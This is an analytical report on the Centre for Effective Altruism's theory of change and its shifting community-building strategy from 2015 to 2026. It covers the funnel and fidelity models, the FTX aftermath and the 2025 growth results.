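# The Centre for Effective Altruism's theory of change and models of community building

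## What CEA does and how its strategy changed from 2015 to 2026

Effective altruism (EA) is both the project of using evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others and the community of people who pursue it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), based in Oxford, works to build and support that community rather than running health or animal welfare programmes itself. In its *CEA press kit*, last updated in November 2026, CEA describes itself as a meta-charity, one that helps other people and organisations do more good.

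CEA lists four principles there. Scope sensitivity means preferring to help more lives rather than fewer. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to people who are nearby or similar to oneself. A "scout mindset" means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already thinks. The fourth principle is that money or time spent on one cause is not available for another. The case for comparing charities rests largely on the empirical claim that some help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources. The causes that effective altruists usually choose are global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). By CEA's count, global health received more than 60% of the grant money from EA-associated organisations between 2012 and 2023.

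The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA at the University of Oxford in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for two existing groups: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. According to the timeline in *About CEA*, the term "effective altruism" came out of the search for the umbrella organisation's name. The movement has no official membership, and CEA does not own it or keep a register of affiliated organisations.

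CEA's most visible programme is its conferences. EA Global is for people already involved in effective altruism, regional EAGx events are run by local organisers with CEA's support, and the newer EA Summits are smaller. EA Global London drew 2,033 people in May 2026. CEA also supports hundreds of volunteer and paid organisers of local and university groups, and works more closely with a few "pilot" universities. Its Community Building Grants fund professional city and national groups. In 2026, EA Funds, CEA's grantmaking arm, took over evaluating these grants, as CEA explained in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*. Online, CEA teaches introductory courses and runs the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A community health team deals with complaints, safety concerns and risks to the movement.

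### The theory of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an organisation's activities are supposed to produce the results it wants. CEA's has more steps than a child vaccination charity's. People encounter the ideas of effective altruism, engage with them more deeply, and then change their careers or donations, which is meant to benefit others. For example, a student hears about effective altruism at a freshers' fair, takes a course, goes to a conference, and some years later chooses a different job or starts giving away part of her income. Giving What We Can, on its page *Centre for Effective Altruism*, describes CEA's aim in terms of the third step, as trying to increase the impact of careers and donations.

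CEA can measure the early steps in its theory of change much better than the last one, the benefit to others. *Fundraising for 2017*, a prospectus from late 2016, reported that student fairs that autumn had produced more than 5,000 newsletter subscribers. CEA knew less about whether people had changed their plans. Over 1,000 people attended the 2016 EA Global, but only about 90 answered a follow-up survey, and they were probably keener than most attendees. Of those who answered, 14% said they had changed their life plans significantly. CEA had almost no data on the benefit to others. It wrote that most of the value of local groups lay in how members would use their careers, and that this made impact hard to measure.

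Even for donations, which can be counted, estimates of CEA's impact depend heavily on assumptions. At CEA's conferences in 2024, 203 people took a full or trial pledge with Giving What We Can, which estimated their lifetime donations at $9.8 million. Zach Robinson (2026), CEA's chief executive, later used a different Giving What We Can estimate: $15,000 of additional high-impact giving per full pledge and a tenth of that per trial pledge. By this measure, the 2024 pledges are worth roughly $1.5 million. Neither figure accounts for how many of those people would have pledged without the conference. Robinson acknowledged that CEA still needed better evaluation of its overall cost-effectiveness.

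Because the last link in its theory of change is so hard to observe, CEA has had to choose its strategy largely on judgement, and that judgement has changed several times.

### Mass media and its disappointments, 2014–2016

Niel Bowerman's *Effective altruism outreach plans* set out in 2014 how CEA might grow the movement. He wanted people to pass through four stages: first contact, getting involved, training, and staying involved without burning out. He borrowed the framework from Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, where he had volunteered. Most of the plan concerned first contact. A new team, EA Outreach, would build a press campaign, a speaking tour and a website around a book by MacAskill due in the summer of 2015, later published as *Doing Good Better*. Bowerman also planned to court a small number of influential people, on whom most of CEA's successes so far had depended.

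The team made mainstream media attention a core part of its strategy for 2015, but called it an experiment. Its main evidence was a single article that MacAskill had published in the online magazine Quartz in August 2014. The article criticised the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral charity stunt, and received nearly 42,000 Facebook likes. Writing for EA Outreach, MacAskill reported that about 10,000 readers had clicked through to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and estimated the resulting donations at $5,000 to $50,000. Three people had taken the lifetime giving pledge and mentioned an online article, perhaps his. He expected perhaps one article in twenty to do as well, so he concluded that the short-run benefits did not justify the time. He guessed that the larger benefits, in contacts and credibility, would come later.

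EA Outreach started with rapid growth as its goal, but by the end of 2015 it no longer thought pure growth was the best thing to focus on, according to *What EAO has been doing, what it is planning to do*. Its *Effective Altruism Outreach winter fundraiser* (2015) explained that the community had to grow to achieve its aims, but that growth might push it off track, for instance if newcomers arrived faster than anyone could teach them the ideas. The team turned to what it called community infrastructure, meaning conferences, websites and the Forum.

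In a comment under *Impact updates 3 of 3*, a CEA staff member reported that mass-media stories had consistently brought little return and that the book campaign had produced mixed results. CEA would now seek publicity only where it could go into depth, such as on podcasts. This seems a little harsh on the book, since by CEA's own figures 143 people, 12% of those who took the pledge between July 2015 and late 2016, had first heard of Giving What We Can by reading it.

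CEA was also still a loose collection of projects until July 2016, when its trustees put all of them except 80,000 Hours under one management. MacAskill introduced that winter's appeal in *CEA is fundraising* (2016). He dropped the practice of reporting a single ratio of money raised to money spent, because CEA now had too many different aims for the ratio to mean much. A commenter replied that for years CEA had made no visible attempt to count the community it was supposed to be growing. CEA largely agreed, and explained that no particular team had been responsible for this before the merger.

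### Exceptional individuals, 2017–2018

In *CEA's strategic update for February 2017* (2017), the merged organisation announced that it would close its advice service for wealthy donors and hand its policy work to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to concentrate on the community. It spent the first months of the year on a donation platform, EA Funds. By December its priority had changed again. Tara Mac Aulay, who had taken over from MacAskill as chief executive, wrote in *CEA update, December 2017* (2017) that CEA now considered the shortage of talent more pressing than the shortage of money, and that a small number of people might account for much of what the community achieved.

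CEA set up an Individual Outreach Team to find such people. *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) gives a second reason for this work. People seek out others like themselves, so the next Peter Singer or Nick Bostrom, philosophers whose work shaped the movement, might never turn up at a local group. The team met about a third of the attendees at one London conference, then took some 30 committed people on a retreat. Four of them then made major changes to their plans, and three of those four stopped earning money to donate and started working on problems directly. CEA admitted that some of this might have happened anyway. The team also took over EA Grants, which had given £370,000 to 21 projects out of more than 700 applicants, and planned to give even more weight to the applicants themselves and less to their proposals.

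CEA applied the same logic to other programmes. It gave more help to the strongest local groups and less to the rest, and it stressed how serious a commitment the giving pledge was instead of recruiting as many pledgers as possible. Giving What We Can gained 848 members between January and mid-December 2017, almost exactly as many as in the same period of 2016, so its growth rate fell from 58% to 35%.

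*CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018) is the fullest statement from these years. It said that the best opportunities to do good lay in helping the long-term future, and that AI was probably the most significant known risk to it, but that CEA did not want a community devoted exclusively or permanently to the problems that then looked most important. Mac Aulay stepped down that spring, and her successor announced a set of models of how the community works in *CEA update, May 2018* (2018), including a funnel with many people at the first stage of engagement and few at the last. In 2018, CEA focused mainly on the people who were already most involved. According to *CEA is fundraising for 2019*, it planned to continue this in 2019 while also helping people who had only begun to take part. The leadership changed again early in 2019, which delayed the promised review of 2018, and by April CEA was no longer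 sure it would publish one.

### A narrower CEA and the turn to universities, 2019–2022

CEA became somewhat more stable under Max Dalton, whom it confirmed as executive director in 2019 after a formal search. *CEA's plans for 2020* (Dalton, 2020) gave the organisation the much narrower role of looking after the places where people learn about and discuss EA principles (events, groups and the Forum). CEA would leave research, career advice, the promotion of giving and cause-specific groups to others. It also planned to separate from Giving What We Can and EA Funds, although Giving What We Can's members had reported more than $20 million of donations in 2019. Dalton thought both projects would achieve more with their own staff and leaders. Later in 2020, CEA put both under independent leadership and closed EA Grants.

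Dalton also said that CEA would support existing members of any age and recruit students and young professionals, since other organisations were better placed to reach people who were rich or mid-career. Surveys showed that many people had discovered effective altruism, or become more involved in it, through local groups and personal contacts, and CEA had found university groups especially good at engaging newcomers. *CEA's strategy as of 2021*, published in January 2021, made expanding support for groups, above all at universities, the particular focus of the year. It described the new approach as less concerned with finding exceptional individuals than the one before 2018. CEA's goals for 2021 still concerned how deeply people engaged rather than how many had heard of the movement.

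CEA's programmes grew rapidly in 2022. By CEA's figures, people made about five times as many connections at its events as the year before, engagement on the Forum nearly tripled, and 208 organisers went through its mentoring programme for university groups. It is unclear how much of this growth came from CEA's strategy, because FTX was also funding effective altruism projects that year.

### FTX, Effective Ventures and the principles-first decision

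The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors, and a US court later convicted him of fraud. In the strategy he published in early 2025, Zach Robinson attributed the rapid growth before the collapse to FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame. He wrote that the movement had then been in "a defensive crouch" for more than two years.

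The FTX collapse affected CEA partly through its parent body. That body registered as a charity in 2012 under the name Centre for Effective Altruism and has since been renamed, as the Charity Commission's *Governance: Effective Ventures Foundation* shows. CEA became one of several projects within it and its American sister organisation, which are together known as Effective Ventures. In December 2023 the two organisations announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A law firm they had hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. They also decided to make each project independent, because the events of 2022 had shown the risks of centralisation.

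Robinson, who wrote that announcement, became CEA's chief executive in February 2024. He had earlier been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the foundation that much of the movement depends on for money. The board had been open to quite different futures for CEA, and Robinson rejected winding it down, splitting it up, renaming it, or turning it into an AI organisation. In August 2024 CEA instead publicly committed to a principles-first approach, which means promoting the general principles of effective altruism above any single cause. Robinson's reason was that he knew of no other set of principles with the same potential. He called the decision "a doubling down on the status quo", which was true compared with Dalton's 2020 plan, but it differed from CEA's position in 2018, when it officially ranked the long-term future first.

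CEA spent the rest of 2024 rebuilding. It cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, while making more than 20 hires. When a reader of the strategy asked how it had managed both, CEA replied that staff costs were a fairly small part of its budget and that cheaper conferences had made a large difference. It began the year with 34 staff and ended it with 42 core staff, so about a dozen people must have left if both counts are on the same basis. CEA deliberately gave community growth a low priority that year, a trade-off Robinson acknowledged. He reversed it in the strategy for 2025 and 2026. Under the heading of "stewardship", CEA would take responsibility for the direction of the whole movement, where before it had mostly provided infrastructure.

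The separation from Effective Ventures has gone more slowly. In January 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expected it to take 12 to 24 months. 80,000 Hours has completed its own exit and now operates through two new British entities (80,000 Hours, 2025). By early 2026, CEA was the last project still inside Effective Ventures, and Robinson was aiming for independence by the middle of the year. CEA's departure remains unconfirmed. Its November 2026 press kit doesn't list a departure among its milestones, but the list also leaves out FTX, so the omission is weak evidence.

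## The case for depth: accurate ideas and highly engaged members

For several years CEA put most of its effort into a limited number of promising or already committed people. Its case for this selective approach draws on five simple models of how a community spreads its ideas and what its members can achieve. CEA collected these models in *Models of Community Building* in spring 2018, and warned that each one captures some things about the community and hides others.

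### Why publicity can backfire

The awareness/inclination model, the oldest of the five, comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), a working paper of the Global Priorities Project, which was then part of CEA. Awareness is how much someone knows about a movement. Inclination is how favourably they feel towards it, or would feel if they knew more. People high on both make up the movement. People who know a lot about it and dislike it are its opponents, and may put others off.

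Cotton-Barratt compared growing a movement through publicity with growing it through advocacy. Publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers report, raises awareness among many people. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people and mainly makes them more favourable to the movement. Which is better depends on what will eventually limit the movement's size. If almost everyone will agree once they hear the idea, as with taking lead out of consumer products, the final size is fixed and publicity helps the movement reach it sooner. If everyone will hear of the idea but only some will approve, as with either side of the abortion debate, small changes in how people feel can greatly change the final size, so advocacy matters more. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism was probably heading for the second outcome.

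He gave the example of a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten members a day and will eventually reach a million. Doing something controversial would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might have joined. At the movement's present size, 1% is only 100 people, fewer than the 300 gained. Reaching a million a month early adds about 82,500 person-years of membership (990,000 people for a twelfth of a year). But the movement would also permanently have 10,000 fewer members, which loses 200,000 person-years over twenty years at full size. The loss exceeds the gain after a little over eight years.

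All of this depends on the 1% staying lost. Cotton-Barratt's dollar estimates, which he described as "basically pulled out of my head", show how much that matters. He valued a new member at about $300,000 of useful work, and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion at perhaps $600,000. He then cut the second figure to $150,000 because opinions fade, which made a new member worth more.

In the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt argued for careful growth but thought the movement might still reach millions of people within twenty to fifty years. He moved closer to the selective approach in a November 2017 foreword. He added that large movements are harder to coordinate and that people differ in how much they can contribute, so the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

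CEA had come to think that inclination was harder to shift than awareness. In the 2015 model, this is a reason to prefer publicity, but the model assumed that publicity and advocacy affect the whole population roughly evenly. CEA also changed this part of the model by choosing to raise awareness among people who were already well inclined.

### Fidelity and dilution

Publicity is especially likely to win attention without goodwill when it gets the ideas wrong. Kerry Vaughan's fidelity model, which CEA adopted in 2017, addresses this problem. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail and nuance survives when someone passes it on. Effective altruism's ideas lose fidelity mainly because people leave parts out. A newspaper, for example, has no room for a large set of connected ideas, so it prints one of them without the qualifications.

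Vaughan judged ways of spreading ideas by four tests: breadth (how many ideas there is room for), depth (how much nuance each idea can have), environment (whether the setting helps people change their minds) and feedback (whether the speaker can adjust the message over time). A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four, while a long conversation or a conference of several days does well.

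Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full argument depends on, among other things, whether someone else would have done the job just as well and what skills a person would gain from it. MacAskill had given the subject 15 pages in a philosophy journal, but the press reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." MacAskill and others had accepted some distortion because such articles reached far more people than the journal did. Vaughan thought the wider reach did not justify the distortion. People were now repeating back to effective altruists that the whole idea was to earn as much as possible and give it to GiveWell's charities.

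Vaughan also worried about dilution, the gradual weakening of ideas as they spread. Effective altruists call a cause high-impact if there are strong arguments or evidence for it and the problem is large, neglected and potentially solvable. After enough simplified retellings, the term might cover any cause with some evidence and a plausible project, and adopting effective altruism would change very little. He was unsure whether this was a serious danger. By 2018 CEA listed dilution among the most important risks to the community, and had widened the term to include the possibility that people less committed to the shared aims would come to dominate. CEA thought members would have to work in fields such as AI strategy, which had no established methods or job descriptions, and that nobody could do such work independently without understanding the whole argument.

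The fidelity model contributed to three changes at CEA. CEA turned from mass media towards books and podcasts, put more weight on meeting in person at conferences and in local groups, and took more interest in the academic credibility of its ideas. The first change was already under way, since the press campaign had disappointed CEA before Vaughan wrote about the model, but the model supplied an explanation.

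The explanation was plausible, but Vaughan supported it only with headlines and common misunderstandings. He did not compare what people understood or felt after reading an article with what they understood or felt after attending a conference. In *CEA's plans for 2021* (2020), CEA planned something closer to a test: a survey of how its target audience understood and felt about effective altruism, and perhaps trials of different messages with students.

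### The circles and the funnel

*The Concentric Circles model* describes six groups of people, sorted by engagement, to help CEA decide whom to reach. Engagement here combines familiarity with the ideas, willingness to act on them and contact with the community. The funnel model is CEA's plan for moving people inwards, and it assigns CEA's projects to the steps between one circle and the next.

| Circle | Typical involvement | What CEA offered in 2018 to bring people in |
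|---|---|---|
| Audience | None yet, but might like the ideas | Nothing specific |
| Followers | A couple of hours; find the ideas plausible but do not act on them | Newsletter, local groups |
| Participants | A couple of days; a trial giving pledge or an EAGx conference | Local groups, Giving What We Can, EAGx, online content |
| Contributors | Weeks or months; the 10% pledge, or running a local group | EA Global, internships |
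| Core | A career devoted to doing the most good | EA Grants, retreats and coaching for individuals |
| Leadership | Running a major organisation or leading the community's thinking | No direct recruitment; some events for existing leaders |

CEA said that engagement is not the same as impact. It gave the example of Bill Gates, who has probably achieved more than nearly everyone in the community but is not highly engaged with it.

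The funnel model comes from sales. A business with too few visitors should work on attracting more, while one with many visitors but few buyers should work on later stages. In 2018, CEA thought its own problem was at a later stage. It believed that many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on pressing problems but needed help with skills and contacts, so it focused on moving contributors into the core rather than on people who had just heard of effective altruism. CEA presented the funnel without figures for how many people were at each stage or moved to the next, which a business would want before deciding where to spend its money.

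CEA noticed that its members, unlike customers, influence one another. A newcomer with a garbled version of the ideas will pass it on, so accuracy matters at every stage.

In *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*, O'Keefe (2018) used the funnel model to plan a year's work for Harvard's student group around "core" members, meaning people who give effective altruism at least 80% of the weight in choosing a career. He quoted CEA's advice that getting a few people all the way through the funnel matters more than moving everyone on by one stage. He therefore wanted less work on giving pledges and more one-to-one conversations, which convey ideas accurately and give organisers slight evidence of who is reliable. One commenter on his draft thought it made effective altruism look like "a secret society".

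### Why a few people might matter most

Concentrating on the bottom of the funnel makes most sense if a few very engaged people can outweigh many slightly engaged ones. The three-factor model offers a reason to think so. CEA treated the good that someone can expect to do as a product:

impact = resources × dedication × realization

Resources are the money, useful labour and other things a person has to offer. Dedication is the share of those resources that goes to helping others. Realization is how efficiently the person uses that share.

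An example with invented numbers shows the effect of multiplying these factors. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, one in ten has resources worth $200,000 a year and the rest have $20,000. One in ten devotes 50% of their resources to helping, and the rest devote 5%. One in ten achieves ten units of good per $1,000, and the rest achieve one. Suppose the factors are also unrelated, so rich people are no more or less generous than anyone else.

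| Number of high factors | People | Units of good per person | Total units | Share of all good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 1 | 729 | 11% |
| One | 243 | 10 | 2,430 | 35% |
| Two | 27 | 100 | 2,700 | 39% |
| Three | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15% |

The 28 people with two or three high factors, under 3% of the group, do 54% of the good. Because the factors multiply, it is also most useful to persuade people who already have high resources and high realization. Raising such a person's dedication from 5% to 50% adds 900 units of good, compared with nine for someone low on both.

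Real people may not fit this example closely. If people with large resources tend to devote a smaller share of them, much of the inequality disappears. CEA believed that people differ greatly on all three factors, and most of all in resources, but that dedication and realization may be easier to influence. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* objects that effective altruists have "latched on" to the idea of such steep inequality. The figures usually used to illustrate this idea, factors of 100 or almost 1,000, compare interventions. Donors don't necessarily differ by as much, because an ordinary donor can give to the best charity as easily as a brilliant one can.

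Realization can also be negative. CEA warned that people who understand the ideas poorly might start harmful projects, or occupy a field and keep better projects out. By the formula, such people do more damage the richer and more dedicated they are. This is a good reason to be careful about whom to empower, but a weaker reason to trust highly engaged people, since Sam Bankman-Fried's prominence in the movement did not prevent the fraud at FTX.

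CEA also argued for depth on the grounds that a close-knit community should achieve more than the same number of people working alone, because people who know and trust each other can specialise and avoid getting in each other's way. As evidence, it said that projects run by people deeply immersed in the community, in places such as Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area, seemed disproportionately valuable. It admitted that this impression might reflect its own biases.

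### The 2021 plans

CEA carried this concern with depth into its plans for 2021, which it divided into recruitment, retention and risk reduction.

CEA recruited mainly among students, because they have free time, flexible plans and open minds. It favoured highly ranked universities, where it expected to find many people who would later be influential. In terms of the three-factor model, CEA was betting on students' future resources, since they have few at present. It acknowledged that students take a long time to have any impact and that their values may change in the meantime.

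The target was to bring 125 people to the point of significant action, such as a change of career plan or a giving pledge, based on a good understanding of the principles. Dalton told a questioner that this would usually take more than 100 hours with good material, and that CEA would interview people about why they had chosen their path and what would change their minds. The questioner had divided a $2.5 million recruitment budget by 125 to get $20,000 a head. Dalton replied that the full cost would probably be higher, since the recruits would also use resources such as the Forum and 80,000 Hours, but that the work with groups would have benefits beyond these 125 people. He thought $20,000 a head would still be a good deal, because a giving pledge might be worth around $73,000 over a lifetime. Robinson later used a figure of $15,000 per pledge, which is less than the cost per recruit. At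 that value, the spending makes sense only if these recruits do considerably more good than a typical pledger, as Dalton expected some to do.

CEA wanted to increase the value that already highly engaged people got from its events, groups and online discussions by 30%. It could not measure value directly, so it planned to count the hours these people spent on content and the new connections they made. One survey question asked how many new people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. Both counts could rise without benefiting anyone outside the community.

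For risk reduction, CEA compared dangers by how likely each was to leave the community, within five years, with 200 fewer engaged people than it would otherwise have. That would have been a serious loss, because CEA believed there were only 1,500 to 2,500 engaged people in the world, according to Ben West, who worked on retention there. He counted people who had, for example, taken the pledge or chosen a career largely because of effective altruism, and who were still applying its ideas. If CEA's 125 recruits met a similar standard, they would increase that number by 5% to 8%.

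*CEA grew a lot in the past year*, published in late 2021, defined a highly engaged member as someone motivated partly by impartial concern for others, who thinks carefully about how to help and takes significant action. Impartial concern disregards nationality, date of birth and species, except where these matter morally. CEA set a high bar for each part of the definition. It decided who qualified by interviewing them or finding other strong evidence, such as a job at an organisation with high standards and close ties to the movement. Using such jobs as evidence is a little circular, because a recruit who takes one counts as a success whatever the job achieves.

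CEA reported in the same update that its main measures had risen significantly over the past year, often more than doubling. Its staff had also nearly doubled, so some of the increase may reflect a larger organisation doing more.

Retention looked good too. CEA checked 129 people who had attended an online conference and taken significant action, and found that about six had left an effective altruist employer and stopped taking part in its projects. This loss of just under 5% was close to an earlier estimate that a fifth of people working at such organisations drop out within five years. But detecting a change in that rate would take a fairly large sample and a lot of manual work, so the check could not show whether CEA's efforts were keeping people involved.

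### What people say influenced them

Much of the evidence that groups and conferences produce engaged people comes from asking those people what influenced them. CEA cited an Open Philanthropy survey of selected people who were doing, or interested in, priority work on the long-term future, which Eli Rose described in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021). About a tenth as many people took it as took that year's EA Survey, the movement's general questionnaire, but they answered many more questions, including some about their life stories and particular organisations. To find out what was working at the time, Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel looked for people whose important influences were likely to be fairly recent. They also asked in several ways what had mattered and drew separate measures from the answers. One part of the results covers local and university groups.

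This is a good way to learn what committed people remember. It cannot show how many others attended a group for a term and lost interest, or how many of the committed would have ended up in the same work anyway. A group can therefore look as influential as one that changes minds even if it mostly attracts people who already planned to do this work.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% named it as the greatest influence on their careers and 7% named CEA, although 59% said CEA had also influenced their plans. Attendees at a CEA conference would presumably have answered differently.

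In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, more engaged respondents were significantly more likely to name groups and EA Global as good influences, which seems to favour CEA's approach. But people who go to EA Global will naturally think of themselves as engaged, and those who have never been cannot name it as an influence. More engaged respondents were also more likely to name personal contacts and the EA Forum as bad influences, so they may simply have had more experiences, good and bad, to report.

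Timing can mislead in a similar way. In *EA Survey 2022*, highly engaged people were more likely to have first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, and less engaged people through 80,000 Hours. The researchers thought this probably largely reflected when each source recruited people, since newer members are less likely to be highly engaged. A fairer test of conferences would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one and follow both for several years.

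## The case for reaching more people, and CEA's return to growth

Most of the evidence for deep engagement comes from people who stayed involved. Supporters of broader outreach think CEA should try to reach many more people, even if most will be only lightly involved. Their argument starts with people who left, people who use the ideas without joining anything, and the largest group, people who have never heard of effective altruism.

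### People the funnel leaves out

Vaidehi Agarwalla and Arjun Khandelwal (2021) objected that CEA's funnel model ranks people by what they contribute to the movement rather than to the world, and that it has only one path, from newcomer to core member. An organiser who plans with the funnel tends to measure the people who stay, because they are easiest to count, and learns little about why others leave. The funnel also poorly describes active members who may never reach the core. Some need years to make a large change. Others will only ever make small ones, but the whole community may suffer if they become disillusioned.

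Some people take donation or career advice from effective altruism but are otherwise not involved. Agarwalla and Khandelwal cited David Nash's suggestion that these people may be the vast majority of those influenced by its ideas. If so, organisers might do more good by giving them the advice and contacts they want than by trying to involve them more deeply. In 2022, Forum debates used the term "big tent" for the wider position.

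In 2019, Agarwalla and a colleague interviewed about 22 people who were considering or making a career change. One, called Daniel in the write-up, came across 80,000 Hours in 2013 or 2014. He researched on his own which jobs were unlikely to be automated, trained as a nurse practitioner and planned to give away half his income, all with very little contact with other effective altruists. Edward first came across the ideas between 2007 and 2011 but became serious about them only in 2018, when applying to EA Global prompted him to read more and go to a local group. From histories like these, Agarwalla and Khandelwal sketched five stages, from discovery to long-term retention, that people can go through in different ways.

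They admitted that their approach ignores how much more some members contribute than others, and gives organisers little help in deciding whom to support. This is a serious gap because CEA's case for depth rests on those differences. The interviews also reveal little about why people leave, since everyone interviewed was still considering a career change. But Daniel's case is a real problem for the funnel, because he was doing a great deal of good by most effective altruists' standards and CEA would hardly have known about him.

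Critics also complained that CEA's preference for students and young professionals neglected people in the middle or later part of their careers. Under the three-factor model, these people already have the resources that students may acquire one day. CEA replied that its strategy described its own focus, not what the whole movement should do. This is a fair answer as long as somebody else reaches out to older professionals. By 2025, however, CEA itself seemed to be short of experienced people. Zach Robinson reported that it could not find enough communications staff, because few people had both the skills and a good understanding of effective altruism. He said in a Forum comment that many of the movement's organisations had put too much weight on shared values over expertise when hiring.

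### Whether silence protects an idea

The fidelity model made CEA wary of social media as well as newspapers. A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists to use social media accepted the model and agreed that Twitter is a bad place for nuance, but thought CEA had drawn the wrong conclusion. The campaigner argued that people discuss effective altruism online whether or not CEA takes part, and that if it stays away, they form their impressions from second-hand versions. CEA should still communicate mainly through books, podcasts and conversations, the campaigner thought, but an official account could at least publish an accurate short version.

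Vaughan compared a tweet with a conference, and the tweet came out worse. For the campaigner, the relevant comparison was between CEA's tweet and whatever people would read without it, and the tweet may well be better than that. But the campaigner had no measurements either and relied on professional experience.

### The stewardship strategy

Robinson came to a similar view. In the strategy for 2025 and 2026, he wrote that the community had underinvested in communications and, by not defending itself, had "let critics define us". He also centred the plan on growth, reasoning that new members would do good through their careers and donations, and that visible growth would show funders, organisers and possible recruits that effective altruism had recovered from FTX.

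He thought growth was achievable because CEA's programmes had shrunk only modestly in 2023 and 2024, despite large spending cuts and little effort to expand. CEA's unfinished data suggested that the movement was still larger than in 2021, before FTX's money arrived. Every group at the pilot universities had received more applications for its introductory course in autumn 2024 than a year earlier.

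In the comments on Robinson's strategy post, a reader named Neel disputed the argument from morale. He doubted that growth was the way to repair a community shaken by FTX, because an influx of newcomers can leave existing members feeling that the movement is drifting away from them. He would have put more effort into governance, trust and an honest account of what had gone wrong. CEA staff replied that they wanted moderate growth over several years, that keeping existing members was part of it, and that they would not lower the bar for admission to selective programmes. Neel then thought that he and CEA probably disagreed little about what to do.

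Another commenter saw a tension between growth and the principles-first approach, because people who accept the general principles are harder to find than people who care about just one of the causes, and because a movement that grows slowly can teach its members more thoroughly. CEA answered by citing a survey of New York University students by Lucius Caviola, Erin Morrissey and Joshua Lewis, which suggested that more than 80% of the students sympathetic to effective altruism were unfamiliar with it.

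This survey is the best single piece of evidence for broader outreach, because it bears directly on the awareness/inclination model. If most well-inclined people are unaware, CEA can grow considerably without persuading anyone who dislikes the ideas. But the survey covered only one selective university in a large city, and agreeing with statements in a questionnaire takes far less effort than the 100 hours of study that Dalton had thought a recruit would need. The results suggest a large potential audience, but they don't measure how many of those students would become highly engaged.

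CEA was willing to accept slower growth to protect quality and cost-effectiveness, and it listed the risks it was watching for: bad actors, scandals, a decline in the community's culture or reasoning, and newcomers having a bad experience. It also kept its selective approach while trying to reach more people. Jessica McCurdy, who leads its growth work, told group organisers that the new strategy was no reason to change their methods. They should still advertise widely at the start of term and then concentrate on the few people who took the ideas most seriously.

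### What grew in 2025

In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported the first year's results. They sorted people into tiers by what each person had done with CEA that year, and counted anyone in a later tier in the earlier ones too. The growth targets had been 7.5–10%.

| Tier | Examples of what qualified someone | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewing three pages of the main website; clicking a newsletter link | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
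| Actively involved | Attending an EAGx conference; finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job after recent contact with CEA | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

CEA comfortably beat its targets and ended two years of moderate decline. Total spending rose by only 0.4%, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office building that CEA had taken over during the year.

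The tiers count use of CEA's programmes, not membership of the movement. In the exploring tier, the number of website visitors who viewed at least three pages rose by about 9,200, which could account for most of the tier's increase of 11,000. CEA had redesigned the site that year, so some of the rise may reflect easier browsing. CEA also does not know most visitors' names, so it had to estimate how many it had already counted elsewhere. On the Forum, where people read and argue about the ideas at length, the number who logged in rose by 1%, and the number who both read widely and wrote something fell slightly. CEA regarded this as progress after two years of decline, and it had more than halved the staff time spent on the Forum.

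EA Global attendance largely defines the "committing to impact" tier. It rose from 2,294 to 2,943, which accounts for about 650 of the tier's 1,000 extra people. CEA said two of its most successful steps were moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. It also said it had kept the same admissions standard, and average satisfaction rose at all three events. This is good evidence that more suitable people were willing to come, but weaker evidence that more people were committing to anything. Li and colleagues acknowledged that attendance alone does not amount to commitment.

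The top tier is closest to what CEA cares about. It counts people who used a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years and hold a job that CEA classes as high-impact, according to public LinkedIn data. Clicking a link in a newsletter counts as using a programme. Daniel, with his nursing job and his donations, would probably not qualify. About 30% of the tier's growth came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs and had only just come into contact with CEA, which implies that roughly 315 of the 450 extra people had newly found such jobs. CEA did not claim to have caused these moves, and thought the figure mostly reflected its work in 2023 and 2024, before the growth strategy began. The 20% for the full year is also an extrapolation, because CEA's supply of data failed in November 2025.

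Several of the smaller figures in the report are wrong. Attendance at EAGx and similar events rose 13%, from 2,866 to 3,238, but CEA printed 20%. The number of highly engaged members at pilot university groups rose 133%, from 36 to 84, but CEA printed 233%, which is the new total as a percentage of the old one. This second mistake seems to recur in two other rows. The errors do not affect the main totals, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables very carefully.

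The cost of the growth varied by tier. Spending on the "actively involved" tier fell by 7% and spending on the "committing to impact" tier rose by 3%, so CEA reached more people in both for about the same money. Costs for the exploring tier rose by 24%, or 59% including marketing and communications. On the higher figure, CEA spent about 27% more per person than the year before. CEA reasonably objects that much of that money went on improving the movement's reputation, but the website and the virtual conference drew on the same team. CEA also left its Community Building Grants out of the model, and expected that including them would have lowered both the growth and the costs.

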